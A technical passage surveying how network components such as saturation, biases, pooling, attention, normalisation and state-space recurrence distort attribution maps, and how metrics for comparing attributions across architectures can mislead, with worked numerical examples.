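These comparisons are of attribution maps, but they are good evidence about the models here because a linear model's SHAP scores follow directly from its weights. Different scores for the same patients therefore mean different weights. This reasoning does not apply to deep networks. The gene counts above came from LIME, but SHAP's scores changed with regularisation in a similarly gradual way.

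Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. They varied either the initial weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then measured how many of the highest-scoring features two networks shared when both predicted the same class.

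The maps generally overlapped less between networks with different initial weights than between networks with different data orders or dropout. This pattern was clear for MLPs on tabular data and weaker for ResNet-20 on images. Apicella and colleagues never ran both architectures on the same dataset, so they do not attribute the difference to architecture. They also warn that low overlap does not prove that the networks work differently, because they compared only the maps.

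For a comparison of architectures, the result is a reason to vary the initial weights and not just the data order.

### A procedure for planted images

A tester who generates the images has the shape and the background separately and can measure reliance without any attribution method. Let $f$ be the difference between a network's two class scores. For each network and test image:

1. Replace the shape with the other class's shape, keep the background, and record the change in $f$.
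2. Keep the shape, replace the whole background, and record the change again.
3. Keep the shape and replace the background in one region at a time, such as the area the shape covers or everything outside it.
4. Divide the changes by the spread of $f$ across backgrounds, since networks scale their outputs differently, and compare the architectures.

The first two steps mostly measure the same thing as accuracy. If the shape shifts $f$ to $+m$ or $-m$ and the background adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, the accuracy is $\Phi(m/s)$. Replacing the shape changes $f$ by $2m$, and replacing the background changes it by $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, so the ratio of the two changes is $\sqrt{\pi}\,m/s$. At 90% accuracy the ratio is 2.3, whichever pixels the network uses. These steps are still a useful check for other clues to the label, such as the watermark.

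The third step shows where the network gets its information. For a region $A$, let $x'_A$ be the image with new background noise in $A$ and the same shape, and define

$$S_A = \frac{E\big[(f(x) - f(x'_A))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{shape})}$$

With white noise, the dataset could have contained every altered image. For a linear model, $S_A$ is the sum of the squared weights in $A$ divided by the sum of the squared weights over the whole image. A network that uses only the top left corner scores 1 there and 0 elsewhere. For non-linear networks, the values for separate regions can add up to more than 1, because the effect of one region may depend on another.

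$S_A$ need not equal the share of importance that a map gives to the same area. For example, suppose a linear model gives weights of size 1 to 512 shape pixels and 0.1 to the other 3,584 background pixels. The gradient map puts 41% of its importance on the background, but $S_A$ for that area is only 6.5%. The map is correct, even though the model relies very little on the background. Comparing $S_A$ between architectures shows whether a difference between their maps comes from what the models learned.

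The third step is harder with smoothed noise and photographs, because replacing only the surroundings leaves a visible seam. For smoothed noise, the tester can draw new surroundings that fit the pixels inside the shape. For photographs, the tester can run a control that replaces an area of the same size far from the shape, which creates a similar seam.

This would help with the MLP and the CNN trained on the multiplicative task with photographs. If changing the surroundings barely affects the MLP's output, the MLP's maps highlight them incorrectly. If changing the surroundings affects the MLP's output much more than the control does, and much more than it affects the CNN's output, the two networks have learned different features and the MLP's maps may be right.

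## How network components change the attributions

Two networks can rely on the same features and still get different attribution maps, because the scores depend on the operations inside each network. The effect of a single operation is easiest to see in a function with one or two inputs, where the scores can be calculated by hand. Such an example proves that a fault can occur, but finding out how much it matters in practice requires measurements on trained networks.

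### Saturating units

A unit saturates when its output stops changing as its input grows. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 and occlusion that replaces $x$ with 0 both give an attribution of 1.

Occlusion fails as well once two features carry the same evidence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes

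$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and either feature alone would keep it there.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, with 0 for an unknown feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This fault leaves parts of an attribution map blank where the evidence is plentiful. If a network can recognise a T from any half of its pixels, covering one small patch doesn't change the output, so the T may stay blank even though the network depends on it completely. A patch large enough to cover the whole T would reveal that dependence.

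Integrated Gradients can also miss part of a learned feature. For example, a ReLU network can compute the smaller of two inputs as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the SHAP rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But the choice matters for a planted shape, because if a unit responds only when two parts of the shape are present, Integrated Gradients may highlight only the fainter part.

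### Bias terms and batch normalisation

For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 3)$ at $x = 2$, the output is 5 but input times gradient is only 2. The bias supplies the other 3. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of every ReLU network splits in this way:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

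Leaving out the 3 is not necessarily a mistake. The function equals 3 at the baseline of 0, so Integrated Gradients from there also gives 2, the full change in output.

A negative bias causes more trouble because it acts as a threshold. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.1$, the output is 0.1, but input times gradient gives $x$ a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. At $x = 9.9$, both scores are zero. A slight change in a pixel can therefore switch a large score on or off. At $x = 10.1$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 0.1, and so does DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input instead of gradients.

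Batch normalisation adds further biases. During training it rescales each unit by the mean and spread of the current batch, but afterwards it uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread $s$:

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,z + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\Big)$$

A batch normalization layer with mean $\mu = 3$, standard deviation $s = 0.5$, scale $\gamma = 1$ and bias parameter $\beta = 0$ computes $2z - 6$, so it has a bias of −6 even though its bias parameter is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Their method, FullGrad, adds the contributions of the biases to the attribution map. This works for CNNs because each convolutional unit has a position in the image.

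They also proved that no map with one score per feature can both let the output be recovered from the map and the input and stay the same wherever the network follows the same linear formula. A linear formula in $d$ features has $d$ weights and a bias, one more number than the map can hold.

Integrated Gradients has the first property but not the second. For a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at the point (4, 4). The output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points, but $x_2$ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the path from the baseline lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight.

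Removing all biases from a ReLU network makes input times gradient equal to Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline. Without biases, the network satisfies $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, so the gradient is the same all along the path from the black image to the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) confirmed this on three image networks in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. The two methods differed by 79% to 98% on average with biases and by at most 1.2% without them. But this agreement does not prove that either method finds the right pixels.

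### Depth and shattered gradients

For any one input, a ReLU network acts as a linear function determined by which units are active. Its gradient is a sum over all paths through active units. A different input activates different units, so the two gradients share only the paths whose units are all active for both inputs.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how fast this overlap shrinks in an untrained network. Suppose each layer has $N$ units and random weights with variance $2/N$. A typical input activates half the units, so each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by $N \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac2N = 1$. Two typical inputs have only a quarter of the units active in common, so each layer multiplies the covariance of their gradients by $N \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac2N = \tfrac12$. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the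 two gradients is $1/2^L$.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which raises both factors by 1, to 2 and 3/2. The correlation therefore shrinks by only a quarter per layer. Batch normalisation slows the decline much further in networks with skip connections.

| Network | Correlation | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | $(1/2)^L$ | 0.001 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
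| Skip connections | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.3 | 0.14 |

Scaling down each layer's output before adding it to the skip connection also helps. With a factor of 0.1, the predicted correlation is 0.7 even after 100 layers.

The proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the gradients of CNNs with 2 to 50 layers on small photographs. As depth increased, the gradients for different images came to resemble random noise much faster in CNNs without skip connections than in those with them. The researchers wanted to explain why deep networks are hard to train, and they expect this shattering to decrease during training.

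The idea that gradient shattering spoils the attribution maps of trained networks is a conjecture. If some shattering remains after training, gradient maps should change abruptly between similar images. The theory compares gradients for different inputs, so it doesn't directly explain speckles within a single map. SmoothGrad should help, because averaging 25 uncorrelated gradients reduces the noise to a fifth. Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a single path, and occlusion doesn't use gradients.

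In deep networks without skip connections, batch normalisation makes most units switch on for about half the inputs, which uses the units better but shatters the gradient. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalisation, units in late layers tend to be always on or always off, which makes the network nearly linear. Hesse and colleagues may therefore have changed the structure of the gradients as well as the biases when they removed batch normalisation from ResNet-50.

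### Pooling and stride

Many CNNs shrink the image by moving a filter two pixels at a time, a stride of 2. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels then covers some pixels more often than others. Counting the filter positions that include each pixel gives a repeating pattern:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the filter weights are equal and every filter position matters equally to the output, the gradient is four times as large at some pixels as at others. This produces a fine grid in the attribution map that is unrelated to the image. Integrated Gradients doesn't remove the grid, because the pattern is the same everywhere along the path. Occlusion with larger patches mostly averages it out. Trained filters have unequal weights, which may weaken or strengthen the grid.

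The grid is technically an accurate description of the network, because the output does respond more to those pixels. But it would score lower against a ground truth that weights all the pixels of a shape equally.

Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. If a pooling unit receives 0.90 and 0.89, input times gradient attributes 0.90 to the first value and nothing to the second. But setting the first to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because the second then becomes the maximum. The SHAP rule attributes 0.455 to the first and 0.445 to the second, which reflects how similar they are. In a planted shape of even brightness, background noise determines which pixel has the largest value, so a gradient map may show scattered dots even when the network responds to the whole shape. Average pooling avoids this by passing an equal share of the gradient to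 each value.

Pooling and stride also limit the resolution of Grad-CAM, which uses the last feature maps. If a network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, Grad-CAM has only one score for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, and it enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Nishankar and colleagues traced the square blocks in their Grad-CAM maps to this enlargement. The blocks appeared in the maps for Swin, a transformer that computes attention within shifting windows, but also in those for two transformers without shifting windows.

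The loss of resolution can be severe for small shapes. A CNN that halves a 64 by 64 image four times ends with a 4 by 4 grid, in which each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The T in XAI-TRIS fits in a box of 24 by 16 pixels and fills 256 of them. Even if the T lines up with the grid, it extends over two cells, which contain 512 pixels. A map that highlights both cells evenly therefore puts only half of its importance on the T, even though those are the correct cells.

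### Recurrence

In a recurrent network, an early input can affect the final output only through all the hidden states in between. Its gradient is a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1} \cdot \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_1}$$

If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, then $0.9^{49}$, or 0.6%, of it remains after 49 steps, and the map fades towards the start of the sequence. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient becomes 107 times as large, and the start of the sequence dominates the map.

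Fading is correct if the network really forgets. For $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, an input 49 steps back contributes 0.6% as much as an equally large input at the last step. The gradient becomes misleading when the network remembers the early input but its units have saturated. Consider

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

with a starting state of 0, a first input of 1 and zeros after that. The state rises to about 0.96 and stays there. With a first input of −1, it would stay at −0.96, so the first input decides the final state completely. These are its scores after 49 more steps:

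| Method | Score of the first input |
|---|---|
| Gradient | about $10^{-38}$ |
| Occlusion, replacing it with 0 | 0.96 |
| DeepLIFT, with all-zero inputs as reference | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0, exact | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0, averaged over 50 midpoints | about 0 |

The last row differs from the exact value because nearly all the change happens just above zero, between the baseline and the first sampled point. Testers can detect this error by checking whether the scores add up to the change in output.

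An LSTM can reduce the fading of the gradient by keeping its memory gate almost fully open. With a factor of 0.99 per step, 61% of the gradient remains after 49 steps. But the gates can saturate, which is one reason Shrikumar and colleagues gave in 2016 for using DeepLIFT on recurrent networks.

### Attention

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which causes double counting. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the output is 6, but input times gradient gives each input 6, for a total of 12. Doubling both inputs quadruples the output, and Hesse and colleagues proved that for such functions Integrated Gradients from zero gives exactly half of input times gradient, so each input here gets 3.

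For a single position and a single value channel, the attention output is

$$O = \sum_j A_j V_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z)$$

The values $V_j$ carry the content of the other positions and the weights $A_j$ determine how much of each to use. The logits $Z_j$ come from another product, of a query and a key. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), has a rule for each operation. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, the method first divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors:

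$$R(A_j) = R(V_j) = \frac12 \cdot \frac{A_j V_j}{O}\, R(O)$$

For the softmax, it replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current input. Inserting the derivative of the softmax into their formula gives

$$R(Z_j) = Z_j \Big( R(A_j) - A_j \sum_k R(A_k) \Big)$$

Finally, it divides each $R(Z_j)$ equally between the query and the key.

Suppose there are two positions, with attention weights 0.8 and 0.2 and values 5 and 10. The output is $4 + 2 = 6$, so the method distributes a relevance of 6. The first product gets 4, split equally between its weight and its value, so each gets 2. The second product gets 2, so its weight and value get 1 each. The attention weights come from the logits 1.386 and 0. The first logit receives $1.386 \times (2 - 0.8 \times 3) = -0.55$ and the second receives 0.

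The negative score makes sense. Raising the first logit shifts attention from the value 10 to the value 5 and lowers the output.

| Rule | First value | Second value | First logit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 4 | 2 | −1.11 | 4.89 |
| AttnLRP | 2 | 1 | −0.55 | 2.45 |
| Attention weights held constant | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

AttnLRP's total falls short of 6 because the linear approximation of the softmax has a constant term, which absorbs the remaining relevance as a bias would. Adding 1 to both logits changes their scores from −0.55 and 0 to −0.95 and 0.40, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same. Holding the weights constant distributes all the relevance but ignores how the network computed them.

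Attention can also destabilise methods designed for CNNs. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, weights each cell of the final grid by a ratio of higher derivatives. When every image patch interacts with every other through one softmax, terms in the denominator can nearly cancel, which makes the weights extremely large. Nishankar and colleagues tested this explanation by adding slight noise to 100 images and measuring how much the maps changed. On ViT-B/16, which has this kind of attention, the median change was 2.03 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.24 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-B, which computes attention within windows, it was 0.18 for both. The results fit the explanation, but the two transformers also differ in other ways.

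Computing attention within windows may make attributions less stable. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, was about 85 times as unstable on Swin-B as on a transformer without windows, though a few extreme images dominate the average. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that the gradient jumps at the hard borders between windows.

### Layer normalisation and gates

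Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, which rescales the features of one input by their own mean $m$ and spread $s$:

$$y_i = \omega_i \, \frac{x_i - m}{s} + \beta_i$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $m$ of the current input's features and divides by their standard deviation $s$, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed values of $m$ and $s$ after training. Doubling every feature doubles both its difference from the mean and the standard deviation, so the output doesn't change. The input times gradient scores for any one output therefore add up to zero, apart from a small error caused by the constant that software adds to prevent division by zero.

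For example, with features of 1, 2 and 6, $\omega = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the third output is 1.39, but its input times gradient scores are 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07, which add up to 0. A rule that treats $s$ as a constant gives −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to 1.39. In a transformer, skip connections carry part of the signal around the normalisation, so the attribution map doesn't vanish completely.

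Gates combine a product with saturation. A gate multiplies a signal $v$ by a number between 0 and 1, usually the sigmoid of another signal $z$. With $v = 5$ and $z = 4.6$, the gate's value is 0.99 and the output is 4.95. Input times gradient gives $v$ a score of 4.95 and $z$ only 0.23, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The attribution map would largely miss a feature that opened the gate, even if nothing could have passed without it.

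DeepLIFT's approach needs an additional rule here, because two factors change at the same time. For a product $ab$ with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, a symmetric rule divides the joint effect equally:

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac12 \Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac12 \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

If the gate is 0.01 and the signal is 0 in the reference, the gate's attribution is 2.45 and the signal's is 2.50, which add up to the full change of 4.95.

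### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks whose update depends on the input:

$$h_t = \tau_t B_t u_t + \bar A_t h_{t-1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the content at step $t$, and the output is $C_t h_t$ plus a fixed multiple of $u_t$. The network also computes $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, and $\bar A_t$ from $\tau_t$. These quantities control what the network stores, keeps and reads out. An input can therefore affect the output as content or by changing how the network handles other content.

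MambaLRP (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) simplifies relevance propagation. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains that MambaLRP treats $\tau_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the denominators of normalisation layers as constants. This makes the recurrence linear in the content, so relevance can be propagated back through it without double counting. The disadvantage is that selection itself receives no relevance.

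MambaLIFT explains the difference in output between an image and a reference image, and attributes part of that difference to selection. It uses the two-factor rule for layer normalisation and for carrying the state forward. For the product $\tau_t B_t u_t$, it gives each factor the effect of changing that factor alone, half of each joint effect with one other factor, and a third of the joint effect of all three. For example, if the factors rise from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 3, 4), the product rises from 1 to 24, and the increase of 23 is divided among them as 5.5, 8 and 9.5.

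Kakati and Puhan tested both methods on small and large versions of VMamba, a state-space model for images. They replaced pixels with the mean colour, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the map ranks the pixels better.

| Method | Small VMamba | Large VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 | 0.01 |
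| Input times gradient | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Both specialised methods did far better than input times gradient, which was close to random. MambaLIFT did slightly better than MambaLRP, but the two were about equal when blurred pixels replaced the originals.

The architecture also affected how closely MambaLRP's scores summed to the class score. The median error was 31% on the small VMamba and 19% on the large one. Kakati and Puhan point out that the model in the original MambaLRP study had no MLP blocks or additive shifts in its normalisation layers, so fewer constants could absorb relevance. Such constants cancel in MambaLIFT because they are the same for the image and the reference.

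Attribution scores can add up correctly and still be misleading. Kakati and Puhan changed the rule for carrying the state forward so that it used only the reference value of $\bar A_t$. The total stayed exactly right, but the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the originals. Replacing the mean-colour reference with a black image gave a correlation of 0.11. When they reset the selection quantities in each block to their reference values, the change in output was almost unrelated to the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to selection (rank correlation −0.09). The tested versions of VMamba have no output gate, so the results don't show how the method handles one.

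### Methods without a rule for an architecture

AttnLRP's rules cover standard softmax attention. They fit only ViT-B/16 among the seven vision transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested. The published software has no specific rules for attention within windows, attention over a shortened set of positions, or linear attention, which replaces the softmax, so it can only use generic rules on networks with these components. The Captum library's standard LRP could not run on any of the transformers because each contained unsupported components.

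Nishankar and colleagues rightly left the AttnLRP results for the other six transformers blank. If AttnLRP scores well on ViT-B/16 and the generic fallback scores badly on Swin-B, part of the gap may come from the architecture and part from the change of rules. Separating the two would require AttnLRP's score on Swin-B, which nobody can compute until someone derives the missing rules. In the attention example, switching from AttnLRP to input times gradient doubled the scores of the values and the logits, although the network was the same.

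Using a different specialised method for each architecture causes the same problem. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared attribution maps with records of where people looked in the same images. They used Grad-CAM and two related methods for CNNs, an LRP variant for vision transformers, and MambaLRP for a state-space model. They report that CNNs have a more diffuse focus and transformers a more fine-grained one. But Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its maps would look diffuse even if the CNN relied on a few small details. Running occlusion or Integrated Gradients on all three architectures would help show how much of the difference comes from the networks.

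Even a method that runs on every architecture may need different settings. In ViT-B/16, the classifier uses only a special class token, so the image patches in the final layer receive no gradient, and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the network. Nishankar and colleagues found that slight noise changed Grad-CAM's maps for this transformer by an average of 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

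## Scoring the attributions across architectures

Testers compare architectures by reducing each attribution map to a score, and the choice of scoring method can favour one architecture. For example, a score based only on a map's highest point favours the smooth, central maps that Grad-CAM produces for many CNNs.

### Scores for planted patterns

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues use three scores. All three ignore the sign of the importance values, so evidence for and against a class counts equally. Let $\mathcal{F}^+$ be the set of $k$ ground-truth pixels and $s_i$ the importance of pixel $i$.

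Precision is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that belong to $\mathcal{F}^+$. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls on $\mathcal{F}^+$:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}^+} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The earth mover's score also takes distance into account. It treats the map as piles of earth and the ground truth as an even layer of the same total weight over the $k$ pixels. If $C$ is the lowest cost of moving the piles into that layer (weight times distance) and $D$ is the largest distance between any two pixels, the score is

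$$1 - \frac{C}{D}$$

In a row of ten pixels, suppose the first three are the ground truth. An attribution map gives these three 0.40, 0.15 and 0, and gives the others 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 1, and 0.55 of that falls on the ground truth. The three highest scores are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, and two of them are on the ground truth, so precision is 2/3. Moving the importance into place takes a total of 1.10, measured as importance times distance, and the largest distance is 9, so the earth mover's score is 1 − 1.10/9, or 0.88.

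| Map | Precision | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map above | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The same, with the 0.20 moved to the tenth pixel | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| All importance on the first pixel | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Equal importance everywhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

For the last two maps, precision is an average over random ways of breaking ties.

The third map would be correct for a network that uses only the first pixel. Precision penalises it heavily because two of its three top-ranked pixels have zero importance. The earth mover's score penalises it slightly because some of the importance has to move to the other two true pixels. Mass accuracy does not penalise it, so mass accuracy is the safest of the three for comparing architectures that may use different parts of a shape. However, a map that highlights only one true pixel also gets perfect mass accuracy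 when the network uses all three, so testers still need to measure separately which pixels the network relies on.

The earth mover's score is nearly the same for the first and third maps, although 45% of the importance in the first map is on the wrong pixels. The score penalizes errors close to the shape only lightly, and that is where suppressors in a smoothed background have the most effect. Mass accuracy penalizes all errors outside the shape equally.

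### Why gradual deletion cannot compare models

Ordinary photographs have no planted pattern to check an attribution map against, so testers often use the network's own output as a reference. In gradual deletion, they remove an image's pixels or patches in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and record the output after each step. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve.

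This can rank attribution methods on one network, but Hesse and colleagues give two reasons why it cannot compare networks. The first is calibration, which is how well a network's probabilities match its actual chance of being right. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in network A's scores, and removing each of four patches lowers that lead by 1. Network B is identical except that all its scores are doubled, so the two networks always predict the same class and their attribution maps rank the patches identically.

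| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, network A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Probability, network B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Network A's map seems better because its probability falls sooner, but the only difference is that B is more confident.

The second reason is that deletion creates unfamiliar images, which reduce some networks' accuracy more than others'. Hesse and colleagues removed the one patch in each image whose loss did the most damage. Accuracy fell by 34 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 24 for the transformer ViT-B/16. After both networks had been trained on images with missing patches, it fell by only 23 and 18 points. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain about 11 points of the original drop for ResNet-50 but only 5 for ViT-B/16. A deletion score would reflect this difference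 as well as the quality of the maps.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to avoid both problems. It works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 equal patches.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained network for 30 passes through the training data. Half of the training images stay intact, and the other half have one random patch replaced with a plain colour.
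3. For each test image, replace one patch at a time and record the drop in the score of the correct class, before the softmax.
4. Add up the attribution map's importance within each patch, keeping the signs.
5. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

With $A_{n,m}$ as the summed importance of patch $m$ in image $n$, and $x_n^{(m)}$ as the image without that patch,

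$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big(A_{n,m}\big)_{m},\; \big(f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big)_{m} \Big)$$

If four patches have summed importance of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and removing them one at a time lowers the output by 2.0, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 respectively, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two patches, and the rank correlation is 0.8. Doubling all the network's scores would double the drops but leave their ranking unchanged, so network B's overconfidence would not affect the correlation.

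Fine-tuning brings images with one missing patch into the network's training distribution. The patch is chosen at random, so the gap's position does not reveal the class, as it can when testers delete the regions that a map highlights. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method.

IDSDS tests a fine-tuned copy of the network rather than the original, though the two seem to behave alike. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between ResNet-50 and its copy, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another CNN, VGG-16. IDSDS also cannot detect errors within a patch, which covers a sixteenth of the image. With 64 patches, the ranking of attribution methods stayed similar (rank correlation 0.90), but most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

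A more basic limitation is that the reference is a kind of occlusion, so an occlusion map made with the same 16 patches would get a perfect score by definition. Like occlusion, the reference misses evidence that two patches share, so a map that credits both would lose points. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that any short explanation simplifies the network and that no single simplification is the correct one.

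The limitation may affect some architectures more than others. If removing any one patch lowers a network's score only slightly, the ranking of the 16 drops depends on minor differences, so the network's maps could get low scores even if they describe it well. A tester could check this by comparing the average size of the drops across architectures, relative to the spread of each network's scores.

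### What a meaningless map would score

The chance level of a score is what a map unrelated to the model would get, and it varies widely. Ignoring the blurred edges of the shapes, the ground truth covers 12.5% of the image in XAI-TRIS's linear task but only 1.6% for the moved and rotated shapes. A mass accuracy of 0.30 is therefore 2.4 times chance in one task and 19 times chance in the other. One way to correct for this is to measure how far a score has risen from chance towards perfection:

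$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For the first ten-pixel map, this turns a mass accuracy of 0.55 into 0.36.

Chance scores can be high in the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the most important pixel lies inside a rectangular box around the object. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 photographs in which the box covered 59% of the image on average, so a randomly placed peak should hit it 59% of the time. In their test, random peaks did so 61% of the time. A score of 0.70 is therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

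Even this understates the problem, because the boxes are usually near the center of the image. A map that always peaks there would hit most of them without any information about the network. A fixed central blob is therefore a fairer comparison for such maps than a random peak.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also used an energy-based version of the Pointing Game, which measures the share of the map's importance that falls within the object's exact outline. This is mass accuracy applied to photographs. Its chance level is 18%, the average share of the image that the object covers. On the transformer Swin-B, Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game score but put only 51% of its importance on the object.

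Some scores have a chance level of zero but are too noisy to use. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the summed importance of the removed pixels. Nishankar and colleagues removed 224 of about 50,000 pixels at a time, with 20 random sets per image. For a given network and method, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 across images. If importance and output were unrelated, 20 random sets would give a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, so nearly all of this variation could be sampling noise. The average scores all lay between −0.07 and 0.09 and did not differ significantly between methods ($p = 0.57$).

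### Measuring chance in heart ultrasound

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) measures the chance level directly and compares the corrected scores with what the networks rely on. The study's two networks, a video CNN and a video transformer, estimate the fraction of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The score is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle.

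The study estimated the chance level by scoring random maps in the same way as the networks' maps. Researchers usually use the ventricle's share of the image, but the study didn't because both networks' maps have only 7 by 7 cells, and a cell counted as ventricle if the tracing covered more than 20% of it. The random maps' average overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles covered fewer cells.

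The study then replaced the ventricle with random pixels from the same scan and compared the effect with that of replacing an area of the same size elsewhere.

| Measurement on adult scans | Video transformer | Video CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to another area | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Scans where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% |

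The overlap scores differ by only 18%, while the reliance on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. Overlap is also a weak indicator of whether a model relied on the ventricle for an individual scan. In pairs where only one scan depended on the ventricle, that scan had the higher overlap 52% of the time for the transformer, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and 67% of the time for the CNN.

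Factors other than architecture could have affected the size of the overlap gap. The study used Grad-CAM for the CNN and a different method for the transformer, and the CNN's predictions were more accurate. When the transformer was retrained with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its overlap was 5.7% of the mean, a third of the gap between the architectures. The study did not retrain the CNN. The difference in reliance is more trustworthy because measuring it does not involve attribution maps, and two independent rounds of replacements gave very similar results.

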